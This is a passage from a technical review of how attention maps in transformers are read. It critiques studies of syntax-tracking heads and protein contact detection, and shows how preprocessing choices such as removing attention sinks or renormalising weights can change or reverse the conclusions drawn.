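| Noun modifying a noun | "chocolate" to "cake" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject | "She" to "baked" | 58.5% | 45.5% |

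The best head for direct objects beats its baseline by almost 47 points, but the best head for nouns that modify nouns beats its baseline by only 0.2 points, so it may do little more than attend to the next word. Five heads in BERT give the next token more than half of their attention on average.

A head can beat a fixed-offset baseline by a wide margin and still follow a simple rule. A head that always attended to the next noun would get both "a cake" and "a warm cake" right, and one that always attended to the previous verb would link most direct objects to their verbs. Clark and colleagues did not compare single heads with such rules. Their results show that some heads select words by more than distance, but not that those heads distinguish a direct object from any other noun that follows a verb.

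One head links mentions of the same person or thing, which is harder to explain by position. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention, 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word, and 69% for a hand-written system of rules.

### Whole sentences

No single attention head came close to parsing a whole sentence. The best one found the grammatical parent of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

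In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) searched larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each with 384 heads, for a head that could parse whole sentences. For each head, they looked at which word each word attended to most, and also computed a maximum spanning tree, which joins all the words of the sentence with the greatest total attention. Although they gave the algorithm the correct root of the sentence, the resulting trees were only slightly better than a chain in which every word depends on its neighbour. They conclude that some heads specialise in particular relations, but none can parse whole sentences.

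The choice of method also changed which model appeared to track grammar better. When the method picked each head's most-attended word, BERT's best head found 86.4% of direct objects and RoBERTa's found 69.3%, although RoBERTa usually does better on language tasks. With the spanning-tree method, RoBERTa did better on the four relations that Htut and colleagues plotted. Such scores are therefore a poor measure of how much grammar a model has learned.

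The heads together may still encode a sentence's parse. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's parent in the parse from the attention weights of all 144 heads, and tested it on sentences it had not been trained on.

| Information given to the classifier | Parents found |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 61% |
| Attention weights and word vectors | 77% |
| Word vectors and distances, no attention | 58% |
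| Word vectors and attention from a BERT with random weights | 30% |

The random-weights control makes attention look better than it should. In that classifier, the word vectors only set how much weight each head gets, so if the heads are useless, the classifier has almost no information to use. The third row is a fairer comparison. By that measure, attention seems to add about 19 points to what one can guess from the words and the distance between them. That is a substantial amount of grammatical information, but extracting it requires a trained classifier.

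### The best of several hundred heads

The single-head results have a statistical problem. Clark and colleagues chose the best-scoring heads for 14 relations from about 4,000 scores (14 relations, 144 heads and two directions). They included five of the relations in their table because heads did well on them. They do not describe choosing the heads on one set of sentences and scoring them on another, which would have removed the advantage of luck.

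Luck matters most when there are few examples. If 384 heads each had a true accuracy of 10%, the highest-scoring one would typically score about 13% on 1,000 examples but about 30% on 27.

Htut and colleagues also report results for a BERT with random weights. Its best head found 12.9% of direct objects, compared with 86.4% for the trained model, and 12.6% of determiners, compared with 96.3%. So luck does not explain the strong results on common relations.

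Chance could explain some of the weaker results. Htut and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy in tracking clausal subjects (as in "What she baked was a cake") rose from 48.1% to 63.0% after further training on inference between sentences. Every percentage they give for this relation is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the data contained only 27 examples. The improvement would then be from 13 correct to 17, with the best head chosen again after the training. Accuracy also rose for adverbial clauses, from 26.6% to 34.5%, so the effect may be real, but the result for clausal subjects adds little evidence for it.

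A head can score well on new sentences without tracking grammar. Among hundreds of heads, a few will reliably attend to the previous word, the next word or the word after that, even on new text. On any grammatical relation, the best of these will roughly match a baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed distance. A good score on new sentences therefore still needs to be compared with that baseline. Reporting results for distant words separately also helps, since easy short links can dominate an average. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on a model's internal vectors also become less accurate as related words get farther apart or more deeply nested.

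### Contacts in folded proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up side by side. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) studied five transformers trained to predict amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Their training included no information about shape.

Vig and colleagues counted two amino acids as in contact if they were within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. For each head, they took the pairs with an attention weight above 0.3 and calculated the share that were in contact:

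$$p = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\,\mathbf{1}[A_{ij} > 0.3]}{\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[A_{ij} > 0.3]}$$

where $f(i,j)$ is 1 for a contact and 0 otherwise. Only 1.3% of all pairs were in contact. In the best head of each model, the share among high-attention pairs ranged from 44.5% to 63.2%.

They took more precautions against chance than the grammar studies did. They left out heads with fewer than 100 high-attention pairs and attention to marker tokens, and they made the significance test stricter in proportion to the number of heads. They also shuffled the weights within each row as a control, and the trained models' best heads clearly exceeded the background rate. Models with random weights, or trained on shuffled sequences, produced no weights above 0.3.

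The definition of a contact also excludes neighbours, which rules out the simplest positional explanation, that a head finds contacts by attending to neighbours. Vig and colleagues did not test other fixed offsets, and contacts are probably more common at some distances than others. But a fixed offset seems unlikely to raise the rate from 1.3% to 45% or more.

This is the best evidence that attention maps can reveal structure that nobody labelled for the model. However, it measures only precision, which is how often a high weight marks a contact, and not what share of a protein's contacts the head identifies. Vig and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because amino acids in contact interact, so one helps predict the other. If so, attention reflects a statistical association here, as it did in the gene models, where it tracked co-expression. The interpretation works better for proteins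 because the association more closely matches the structure that biologists want to find.

The same paper reports a result about single positions that is easy to misinterpret. One head gave 64% of its attention to positions where the cell chemically modifies the protein after making it, although these are only 0.8% of positions. But according to an appendix, the head also gave 83.2% of its attention to one amino acid, cysteine. Cysteines often bond with each other, which is one such modification, so the head may be picking out cysteine whether or not it is modified. Shuffling the weights cannot rule this out, but comparing the head's attention to modified and unmodified cysteines could.

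Vig and colleagues call all their analyses "purely associative", so even the contact result does not show that the models use these heads to make predictions.

### Decoders and two-step links

Decoders complicate the search for grammar because a word cannot attend to later words. In "He sat on the chair", the parent of "on" is "chair", which comes later, so "on" cannot attend to it. But "on" can attend to "sat", which is the parent of "chair". *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) scored such two-step links as well as direct ones in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, counting a link as found if the later word attended most to the earlier one.

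A second round of scoring left out adjacent pairs to check for heads that only attend to the previous word. The table gives the best head's accuracy in Llama 3 8B.

| Link | All pairs | Adjacent pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| "sat" and "chair" (one step) | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| "sat" and "on" (two steps) | 69.5% | 48.8% |
| "slice" and "cake" in "slice of cake" (one step) | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| "slice" and "of" (two steps) | 82.9% | 41.5% |
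| "cats" and "dogs" in "cats and dogs" (one step) | 47.9% | 47.8% |
| "cats" and "and" (two steps) | 51.9% | 36.1% |

The two-step link beat the one-step link in all nine comparisons for these three constructions and three decoders when all pairs were included, but in only four when adjacent pairs were excluded. Sashida and colleagues' claim that the main patterns persist is therefore too strong for the advantage of two-step links. About 85% of the pairs like "slice" and "of" were adjacent, so a head that attends to the previous word would get most of them right.

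They then tested whether the heads matter. In each model, they selected the 10% of heads that scored best on a link and flattened their attention. They left the first token's weight unchanged to avoid disturbing the attention sink, and spread the rest evenly over the other available tokens. They measured how this affected performance on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage that requires broad context. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, using the links from "sat" to "chair" and "on".

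| Heads flattened | Drop on BLiMP (points) | Drop on LAMBADA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% on the one-step link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Best 10% on the two-step link | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All three drops were larger than those from random sets of the same number of heads. Elsewhere, however, heads chosen for loosely attached clauses did no more damage than random ones, and in Llama 3 8B the gap between chosen and random heads narrowed on LAMBADA.

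These heads matter to the model, but the evidence that they matter because of grammar is weaker, for two reasons. First, flattening them hurt performance on LAMBADA far more than on BLiMP, as one would expect if many of them serve general purposes, such as keeping track of nearby words. Second, the random heads are a weak baseline. A head that gives 95% of its attention to the first token hardly changes when flattened, because only the other 5% is redistributed. Many heads in large decoders are like this, but heads that attend most to a related word are not.

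A stricter control would use heads whose attention is equally concentrated, but on something else. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads in small Pythia models help resolve ambiguous words, used a partial version of this control. It compared each target head with another from the same layer that had scored lower on disambiguation.

### Maps that still look linguistic

Abdelhalim and colleagues report that attention maps still looked linguistic after they shuffled the token vectors or added noise. This would seem to cast doubt on all these findings, but they give it only one sentence among their results. They don't state which models it covers, how much noise they added or how they judged that a map looked linguistic. They show no altered map and report no accuracy score for one, and their tables all concern separate experiments on word vectors.

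The finding is still plausible. Like GPT-2, BERT uses separate position vectors, so shuffling only the token vectors would leave the positions intact. Heads that attend to the next word could then produce much the same diagonal stripe as before. Because neighbouring words are often grammatically related, this is a good reason not to trust a map by eye.

Htut and colleagues' tests on an untrained BERT show that high accuracy on direct objects does not come from the architecture alone. But they don't show whether a trained head relies on the words or only on their positions, because random weights also destroy the heads that track position. Repeating the direct-object test on a trained BERT with shuffled token vectors would help separate the two. If accuracy stayed near 87%, the head could not be using the words. If it fell to about 40%, the head would be doing no better than always picking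 the word at a fixed distance.

### Structure that one can read and structure that the model uses

Even a perfect score would only show that an observer can read the relation from the map. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this in their reply to Jain and Wallace. They said they wanted to know what a model had learned, and that finding a head that tracks grammar is important even if the model doesn't always use it for a given task.

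Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models behave more grammatically when probes can recover grammar from them more accurately. They probed the vectors inside 32 models rather than their attention maps. One probe was a linear map trained to place words so that the distances between them matched their distances in the parse. They then compared each probe's accuracy with the model's score on BLiMP.

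This probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores between models, which was not statistically significant. Two of the three grammar probes predicted performance on one kind of test, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. But a control probe designed to ignore grammar also predicted performance on a different test, so a single success may be due to chance.

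The comparison within models is more informative. On hard test sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model had scored the grammatical sentence above the ungrammatical one. In three of the four sets, the two results agreed only 40–60% of the time for most models.

A comparison of 32 models can miss a modest relationship, especially if most of them have similar scores. The paper also did not intervene on the vectors, so it cannot show that the models ignore the structure that the probes found. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) instead probed for whether a sentence is grammatical at all, and compared the probes with the models' own probabilities on pairs of sentences. The probes did up to 13.4 points worse than the probabilities in small models, but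 caught up as models grew and then did up to 6.9 points better. Internal vectors in large models can therefore be a good guide to grammaticality, though this doesn't show that the models rely on a parse.

The most direct test for attention is in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026). Earlier work had found four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects clearly more often than a positional baseline. Timkey and Linzen gave the model openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. They then forced all four heads to attend only to "window" from the position of "is".

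They measured how far the model treated "woman" as the subject by comparing the full sentence with two simpler ones:

$$\sigma = \frac{P(\text{full}) - P(\text{window})}{P(\text{woman}) - P(\text{window})}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of "amused" when the only choices are "amused" and "dusty". The labels "woman" and "window" refer to the openings "The woman is" and "The window is". Suppose $P$ is 0.9 after "The woman is", 0.1 after "The window is" and 0.85 after the full opening. Then σ is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94.

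That was also the average across Timkey and Linzen's sentences before the intervention. If the model relied on these heads to identify the subject, forcing them to attend to the wrong noun should have brought σ below 0.5, but it fell only to 0.72. In the invented example, the probability of "amused" would fall from 0.85 to about 0.68.

They also redirected random sets of four other heads in the same way. On the two chosen words, the random heads had a larger effect than the subject–verb heads in 12.3% of simulations, too often to conclude that the subject–verb heads are special. On a second measure, which covers all possible next words, they did so in 3.5% of simulations, just under the usual 5% threshold.

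This comparison may underrate the subject–verb heads. Forcing a random head to attend to a noun can make it pass on information it normally wouldn't, which inflates the baseline. The modest fall in σ, which does not depend on that comparison, suggests that information about the subject also reaches the verb by other routes. Timkey and Linzen add that the heads may have mattered more at an earlier stage of training. Their experiment covers one small model and 48 sentences of a single type, so larger models may differ.

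Work on translation supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in EuroLLM 1.7B that attended strongly to the words needed to resolve an ambiguity, such as the gender of a pronoun. Raising that attention to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. Because the heads might already have been attending as much as was useful, the paper also tested values down to 0.01. It concluded that the heads were not crucial for resolving the ambiguity.

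Other components may contribute more to grammatical processing. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time while a model made grammatical changes to sentences. Many heads contributed, none was a bottleneck, and the feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect. Some models do concentrate grammatical processing in a few heads. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found individual heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse that steer the syntax of a translation, but it found them by replacing each head's output and measuring the effect, without first looking for grammatical patterns in the attention maps.

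## How preprocessing changes what attention maps appear to show

Clark and colleagues report that leaving out BERT's marker tokens made little difference for most heads when they looked for grammatical patterns in attention. In other studies, similar preprocessing has changed the conclusion, and in a few it has reversed it.

### The usual steps and their assumptions

Researchers rarely analyse attention weights exactly as the model computes them. The table lists the most common changes.

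| Step | What the analyst does | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop special tokens and renormalise | Deletes the weights on BOS, separators or punctuation and rescales the rest to sum to 1 | The amount of deleted attention doesn't matter |
| Merge word pieces | Adds or averages the weights of a word's pieces | The pieces act as one unit |
| Average heads or layers | Combines many maps into one | The heads do similar jobs, and a position holds similar information in every layer |
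| Apply a threshold | Keeps only weights above a cut-off | Small weights are noise, in short and long texts alike |
| Make the map symmetric | Adds each weight to the one in the opposite direction | The relation has no direction |
| Subtract background | Subtracts what the two positions' total attention would predict | A token that attracts attention from everywhere is uninformative |
| Weight by value norm | Multiplies each weight by the length of the transformed value vector | The vector's direction doesn't matter |
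| Remove the ineffective part | Keeps only effective attention | Attention that cannot change the head's output is irrelevant |

Even a routine step such as merging word pieces can change how words rank by attention. Suppose a rare word consists of three pieces, each with a weight of 0.1, and a common word is a single token with a weight of 0.2. Adding the pieces' weights gives the rare word 0.3 and ranks it first, while averaging them gives it 0.1 and ranks the common word first. Adding is better for measuring how much of a head's attention a word received, because each weight is a share of that attention.

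Vig and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for proteins, which can keep at most three weights in any row, since four would add up to more than 1. If a head spread its attention evenly over ten amino acids in contact with the current one, the threshold would remove all ten weights, and the head would appear to attend to none of them.

Making an attention map symmetric is suitable for studying contacts between amino acids, because contact is mutual. It is less suitable for studying grammar, because dependencies have a direction ("cake" depends on "baked", not the reverse). In a decoder, the causal mask allows attention in only one direction, so making the map symmetric just copies each weight into the empty half.

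### Two heads and a reversal

Two heads might link "cake" to its parent, "baked". Head A puts 0.90 of its attention on the BOS token and 0.08 on the parent, and splits the remaining 0.02 equally among six other tokens. Head B puts 0.10 on BOS, 0.30 on the parent and 0.10 on each of the six others.

| Treatment of the weights | Head A | Head B | Better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight on the parent | 0.08 | 0.30 | B |
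| BOS dropped and the rest renormalised | 0.80 | 0.33 | A |
| Threshold of 0.2 on raw weights | No link | Link | B |
| Most-attended token | BOS | Parent | B |
| Most-attended token, ignoring BOS | Parent | Parent | Neither |
| Norm-weighted, if A's value vector for the parent is four times as long as B's | 0.32 | 0.30 | A, narrowly |

Renormalising a row without BOS gives exactly the weights that softmax would have produced if the head could not attend to BOS and all the other scores stayed the same. The 0.80 therefore describes a hypothetical version of head A, and the real head may do almost nothing at this position.

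An appendix by Cunningham and Muça Cirone shows what renormalising leaves out. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, the ordinary tokens' part of a head's output is

$$w = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the average of their value vectors under the renormalised weights. For head A, the missing factor is 0.10, and for head B it is 0.90. Multiplying the renormalised weights by these factors gives back the raw 0.08 and 0.30. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the length of $\hat{w}$ stays roughly constant within a head, so the amount a head takes from ordinary tokens is close to proportional to $1-\alpha$. If $\hat{w}$ were equally long in the two heads, head A would take about a ninth as much from ordinary tokens as head B.

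B therefore supports claim (b), about how much information passes between two positions, better than A does, unless A's value vectors are much longer. A is a good candidate for the weaker sense of claim (c), that an observer can recover the relation from the map. Among ordinary tokens, A gives the parent four times as much weight as all the others combined, whereas B gives the parent half as much weight as the others combined. If A did this across many sentences, and more reliably than a fixed-offset baseline, its queries and keys would clearly be sensitive to the relation, even if the head passed on little information. We can't tell from either number whether "baked" affected the model's prediction.

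The order of the steps also affects the result. Averaging the two heads first gives BOS a weight of 0.50 and the parent 0.19, and removing BOS and renormalising then raises the parent to 0.38. Removing BOS and renormalising within each head before averaging gives the parent 0.57, because head A then counts as much as head B even though almost all of its attention was on BOS. The description "We removed BOS and averaged over heads" could refer to either procedure.

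### Leaving out markers, punctuation and first tokens

Kobayashi and colleagues claimed that BERT plays down common words through value vectors, not attention weights. They based this on two correlations with rarity, 0.75 for vector length and 0.06 for attention weight. In a footnote, they repeat the calculation without special tokens, full stops and commas, and the correlation falls to 0.69 for length and rises to 0.28 for attention weight.

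The excluded tokens make up only about 11% of the text, but they are very common and receive very large weights. Including them hides a tendency for rarer words to get somewhat more attention than other ordinary words. The main conclusion still holds, because length tracks rarity much more closely than attention does. But the claim that attention plays no part depends on counting commas and separators as common words.

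The first token can change a conclusion more drastically. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used entropy to measure how concentrated each head's attention is in LLaMA 3.1 8B. Entropy is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention and high when attention is spread out. An even spread over 3 tokens has an entropy of about 1.1, and one over 14 tokens about 2.6.

| Quantity | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
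|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contribution weights | 1.79 | 2.27 |

With the first token included, attention weights are the most concentrated of the three quantities, so accounting for the value vectors seems to show that heads draw on more tokens than their maps suggest. Without the first token, attention weights are the most spread out, and the value vectors seem to make heads more selective. Cunningham and Muça Cirone draw this second conclusion and state that it applies to the later tokens, but someone who computed entropy on complete maps would report the opposite.

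In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine many of these steps in a single practical method. They train a chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and use attention to decide which tokens should count most. The model first judges which response is better. The researchers then take the last layer's attention from the model's one-word verdict to each response, average it over the heads and over both orders of presentation, and renormalise it within each response. In the first of their two models, the opening token of a response received 12.55% of the attention on average, roughly 30 times an equal share given that responses averaged about 250 tokens.

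Huang and colleagues found in their data that these opening tokens usually belonged to unimportant starting phrases, so they reset the first token's weight to an equal share in every response of five tokens or more. This is reasonable when a response begins "Sure, here is", but if the first word is "No", that word may be the answer.

After the reset, words of judgement such as "True", "No" and "Negative" accounted for seven of the ten tokens with the highest average weights in that model. Short responses could produce this ranking. The weights within each response sum to 1, so every token in a very short response has a large weight. Words like "True" and "No" often make up most of a short answer, so they could top the list even if attention were spread evenly. One word fragment, "Ye", averaged 0.82 in rejected responses, which suggests that those responses were very short, possibly too short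 for the reset. Multiplying each weight by the length of the response, as the training formula does, would allow a fairer comparison. The method may still improve training, but its list of top tokens is poor evidence about what the model attends to when it judges.

### Replacing weights with norms or effective attention

Kobayashi and colleagues reversed a published conclusion about translation models by replacing attention weights with norms. Earlier studies had tried to identify the German word a transformer treats as the source of each English word by picking the one with the highest attention weight. These alignments were noisy, which suggested that attention was a poor record of the correspondence between words. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model five times with different random starting values and compared its alignments with ones made by people. The model's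 alignments were reasonably accurate when they picked the word with the highest norm-weighted attention instead.

They also noticed that different layers can align different words. In their example, the decoder has just received "a" and must produce "student". The earlier layers attend to "ein" ("a"), and the later layers attend to "Schüler" ("student"). An analyst who scores every layer against the word about to be produced will mark the earlier layers wrong, even though they aligned "a" correctly. Some apparent noise in attention can therefore come from the scoring rule, and correcting the weights would not remove it.

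Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared weights and norms more broadly in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*. They ranked the heads of BERT and RoBERTa by how well each identified five relations: subjects, objects, two kinds of modifier, and mentions of the same thing. One method predicted the related word from the attention weights and another from the norms. Two others masked one word of the pair and predicted the word whose weights or norms changed most.

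The four methods produced different rankings of which heads were best. The rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.38 for BERT and below 0.49 for RoBERTa. A claim like "these heads encode subjects" can therefore depend on whether the researcher used weights or norms. These correlations somewhat exaggerate the problem because they cover all the heads, and most heads probably have little to do with a given relation, so their order is largely noise.

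Ma and colleagues suspected that some high-ranking heads simply link words that often occur together. To find these heads, they made two sets of false examples. One set replaced a word with another form that made the sentence ungrammatical, such as "introduction" for "introduced". The other labelled unrelated words in a sentence as related. They then lowered the rank of heads that also scored well on the false examples.

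Correlations between the rankings rose by more than 0.1 after this correction. The chosen heads also did better on grammatical word pairs that rarely occur together, by about 9 percentage points in BERT and 4 in RoBERTa, without doing worse on ordinary pairs. The second result is more convincing, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. The ranking also became less sensitive to the choice of test sentences. Across sentences of different lengths and complexity, correlations between rankings ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 with the correction and fell as low as 0.22 without it.

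Even this study uses an easily overlooked filter. It counts a prediction as correct if the related word is among a head's top three, because a separator or punctuation mark often ranks first. Under this rule, heads A and B in the example would both get full credit. A random choice among 20 words would also succeed 15% of the time instead of 5%, so these scores are not comparable with those of studies that count only the top word.

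*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) uses effective attention to re-examine BERT on several language-understanding tasks. Separator tokens were prominent in the raw maps but less so in the effective maps, where features relevant to the task stood out more. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying the model's behaviour because it contains only what can affect the head's output.

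This is a good argument for claims about what a head contributes, but not for claims about what it selects. A raw map with most of its weight on separators is also informative, because it shows that the head gave little attention to anything else.

### Symmetry and background in protein maps

Vig and colleagues found contacts between amino acids in the raw weights of single heads. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, processed the maps much more heavily. They made each map symmetric and then applied the average product correction, which biologists had devised for comparing related protein sequences:

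$$S'_{ij} = S_{ij} - \frac{S_{i}\,S_{j}}{S}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the symmetric score for positions $i$ and $j$, $S_i$ and $S_j$ are their totals, and $S$ is the total for the whole map. The fraction is the score expected if attention depended only on how much each position attracts overall.

Suppose the whole map adds up to 20. Two popular positions have totals of 4 and 3, and the score between them is 0.8. Two unpopular positions have totals of 1 each, and the score between them is 0.4. The expected scores are 0.6 (4 × 3 / 20) and 0.05 (1 × 1 / 20), so the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.35, which reverses the ranking of the two pairs. A position that receives attention from everywhere, such as a sink, loses most of its apparent links after the correction.

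Rao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to combine the corrected maps of all the heads, using as few as 20 proteins of known shape. Their largest model predicted contacts better than an established method based on comparing related sequences. The maps together therefore contain a great deal of information about a protein's shape, but this does not show that someone looking at one raw map would see it, since the result also depends on the symmetry, the correction and the classifier's choice of heads. Vig and colleagues used none of these three, though they did use a threshold and pick out the best head, so the basic finding that attention reflects contacts does not depend on Rao and colleagues' preprocessing.

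### Deciding which heads are idle

Analysts sometimes leave out whole heads that appear idle. The usual sign is a large average weight on the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared this score with 11 others, including the average length of a head's output and that length divided by the layer's average. For each input, they zeroed the outputs of heads that passed a threshold, and they looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

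| Models | Heads removable by first-token weight | Heads removable by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (4 models) | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (6 models) | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-2 (4 models) | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| All 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

They conclude that the first-token score misses more than 7% of heads that are inactive. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it compares one score with the best of eleven, chosen separately for each model. The first-token score still did best in three of the 14 models. But the length of the output relative to the layer's average did best in eight, so the advantage does not come only from having many scores to choose from.

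The OLMo-2 models account for much of the difference. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say that heads with dormant-looking attention patterns do not have dormant outputs, but the thresholds suggest another explanation for OLMo-2. To mark 15% of heads as idle in one of these models on MMLU, they had to lower the threshold for average first-token weight to 0.077, and the other 85% of heads gave the first token even less. Selecting heads by this score therefore removed many that had no strong sink by the usual standard of 0.3. The score's failure in OLMo-2 is weak evidence about heads that do have one.

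The same 15% required a threshold of 0.265 on another set of questions, PIQA. Prompt length may explain part of that difference, since the MMLU prompts included five worked examples and the PIQA prompts had none, and the first token's average weight is higher in a short text even when attention is spread evenly. The thresholds for relative output length were much closer, at 0.457 and 0.435.

A small adjustment to a score can change which heads it selects. In Llama 3.1 8B, dividing each head's first-token weight by its layer's average replaced about two in five of the selected heads.

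The test favors measures based on the length of a head's output vector, because removing a head whose output is close to zero can hardly matter. This is fine if the goal is to find heads that can be safely removed. But the set of removed heads changed from one input to the next, so a head that is idle on one input may be active on another.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, found similar problems with filtering heads by their sinks. They removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. Removing one head with a sink score of 0.76 improved the model's combined result on two hallucination tests by 1.36 percentage points, while removing another with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91 points. A filter based on sinks could therefore discard a head the model needs. These heads are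 among a few chosen to illustrate the contrast, so the results don't show how often this would happen.

### Removing sinks from maps of images

Models that answer questions about images also have sinks. Some are image tokens, which usually cover a patch of background and attract attention whatever the question. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) removed these image-token sinks in a way that allows an unusually clear comparison of maps before and after. Their main test used questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking the object each question was about.

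They found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's text sink. They then reduced the key's component in this direction to the typical value for image tokens and recomputed the attention. The table shows the effect in the four models that have strong image sinks and whose layers attend to the whole prompt.

| Model | Most-attended image token is in the box | Share of the question's attention on the text sink | Accuracy |
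|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% |

Before the edit, an analyst looking for the most-attended part of the picture would have concluded that these models never attended mainly to the right object. After the edit, they would have concluded that InternVL3.5-8B usually did. Attention to the object had not increased, but it now ranked highest because the sinks above it were gone. The models' answers barely changed, so the edit changed what the map appeared to show much more than what the models did.

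The experiment also tests the assumption behind renormalising that, without the image sinks, their attention would go to the rest of the image. Removing the sinks from an attention map and rescaling the other image tokens to sum to 1 raises the object's share. In these models, however, attention freed from the image sinks went back to the text sink. When Zhang and colleagues forced it onto the image, attention to the object increased by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy did not improve. A larger renormalised share is therefore not evidence that the model would draw more information from the object without the sinks.

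The choice of layer can matter as much as the removal of sinks. At the best layer of the unedited Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token was in the box for 80% of images, compared with none at the layer where sinks were strongest. The 80% is somewhat optimistic because finding the best layer required knowing where the objects were. Even so, reading the wrong layer could lead to the conclusion that the model attended to the wrong place. In Pixtral-12B, however, one sink ranked first at every layer, so no choice of layer would have helped.

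Cleaned maps locate the relevant object better than raw maps do, although they do not show that the object received more attention. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of map to choose a part of the photograph to enlarge and show the model again. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged part missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% of the time with the cleaned map. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, showing the model the enlarged part raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with raw maps and 4.1 points with cleaned maps.

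The edit is harmless only in some models. In Google's Gemma 4, most layers attend only to nearby tokens and often cannot reach the text sink, so image tokens act as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary length, which dominate the attention output in those layers. Editing them considerably changed the output of the 12-billion-parameter version but did not clear the map. Deleting these sinks as noise would remove much of what the layers pass on.

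Analysts also have to decide which tokens are sinks, and a published criterion can mark tokens that are relevant to the answer. Yoo and colleagues applied two such criteria to Qwen2.5-Omni, both based on unusually large entries in a token's vector. The criterion from work on language models usually marked one token per layer, while the one from work on vision marked most of the tokens in the deeper layers. When the question was whether a helicopter was visible, the vision criterion marked highly attended image tokens that showed the helicopter, so filtering by it would have removed the evidence for the answer.

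They also suppressed the model's main sink by setting the largest entry of its key to zero. This nearly removed the sink from the maps, but accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 65.8% to 61.3%. In a second model, SALMONN2+, accuracy on another set fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who removed extra sinks from the image but left the main one in place to absorb the attention the others had received. Two interventions that make a map look cleaner can therefore affect the model very differently.

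### Filters in the tests themselves

Studies that compare measures of importance have to decide which tokens to include. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights by removing tokens, they excluded sinks, which they defined as tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the BOS token. They argued that removing sinks during the test would disproportionately harm the results for raw and norm-weighted attention and obscure the importance of meaningful words.

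An appendix repeats the test with sinks included. Raw attention ranks them first, and removing the top-ranked tokens makes the models collapse immediately. When contribution weights are used to rank the tokens instead, performance declines much more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone take this as further evidence for their measure, because raw attention wrongly ranked the sinks as the most critical tokens.

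But the main test scored a ranking higher when removing its top tokens did more damage. By that rule, raw attention does better than contribution weights once the test includes sinks, because removing the tokens it ranks first does the most harm. BOS is the same in every prompt, which is a good reason to exclude it from the test. If it is included, though, the damage from removing it shouldn't count against attention.

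The other half of the appendix test, which removes the lowest-ranked tokens, also has an exception. Qwen3-8B relies on several sinks, and most of the measures rank some of them as unimportant, so removing those sinks makes its performance fall early. The finding that contribution weights are the most faithful measure therefore applies to ordinary tokens, with sinks excluded. When the researchers ranked tokens across all layers together instead of separately in each layer, contribution weights kept their advantage in most conditions, though the results were less stable.

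### What a study should report

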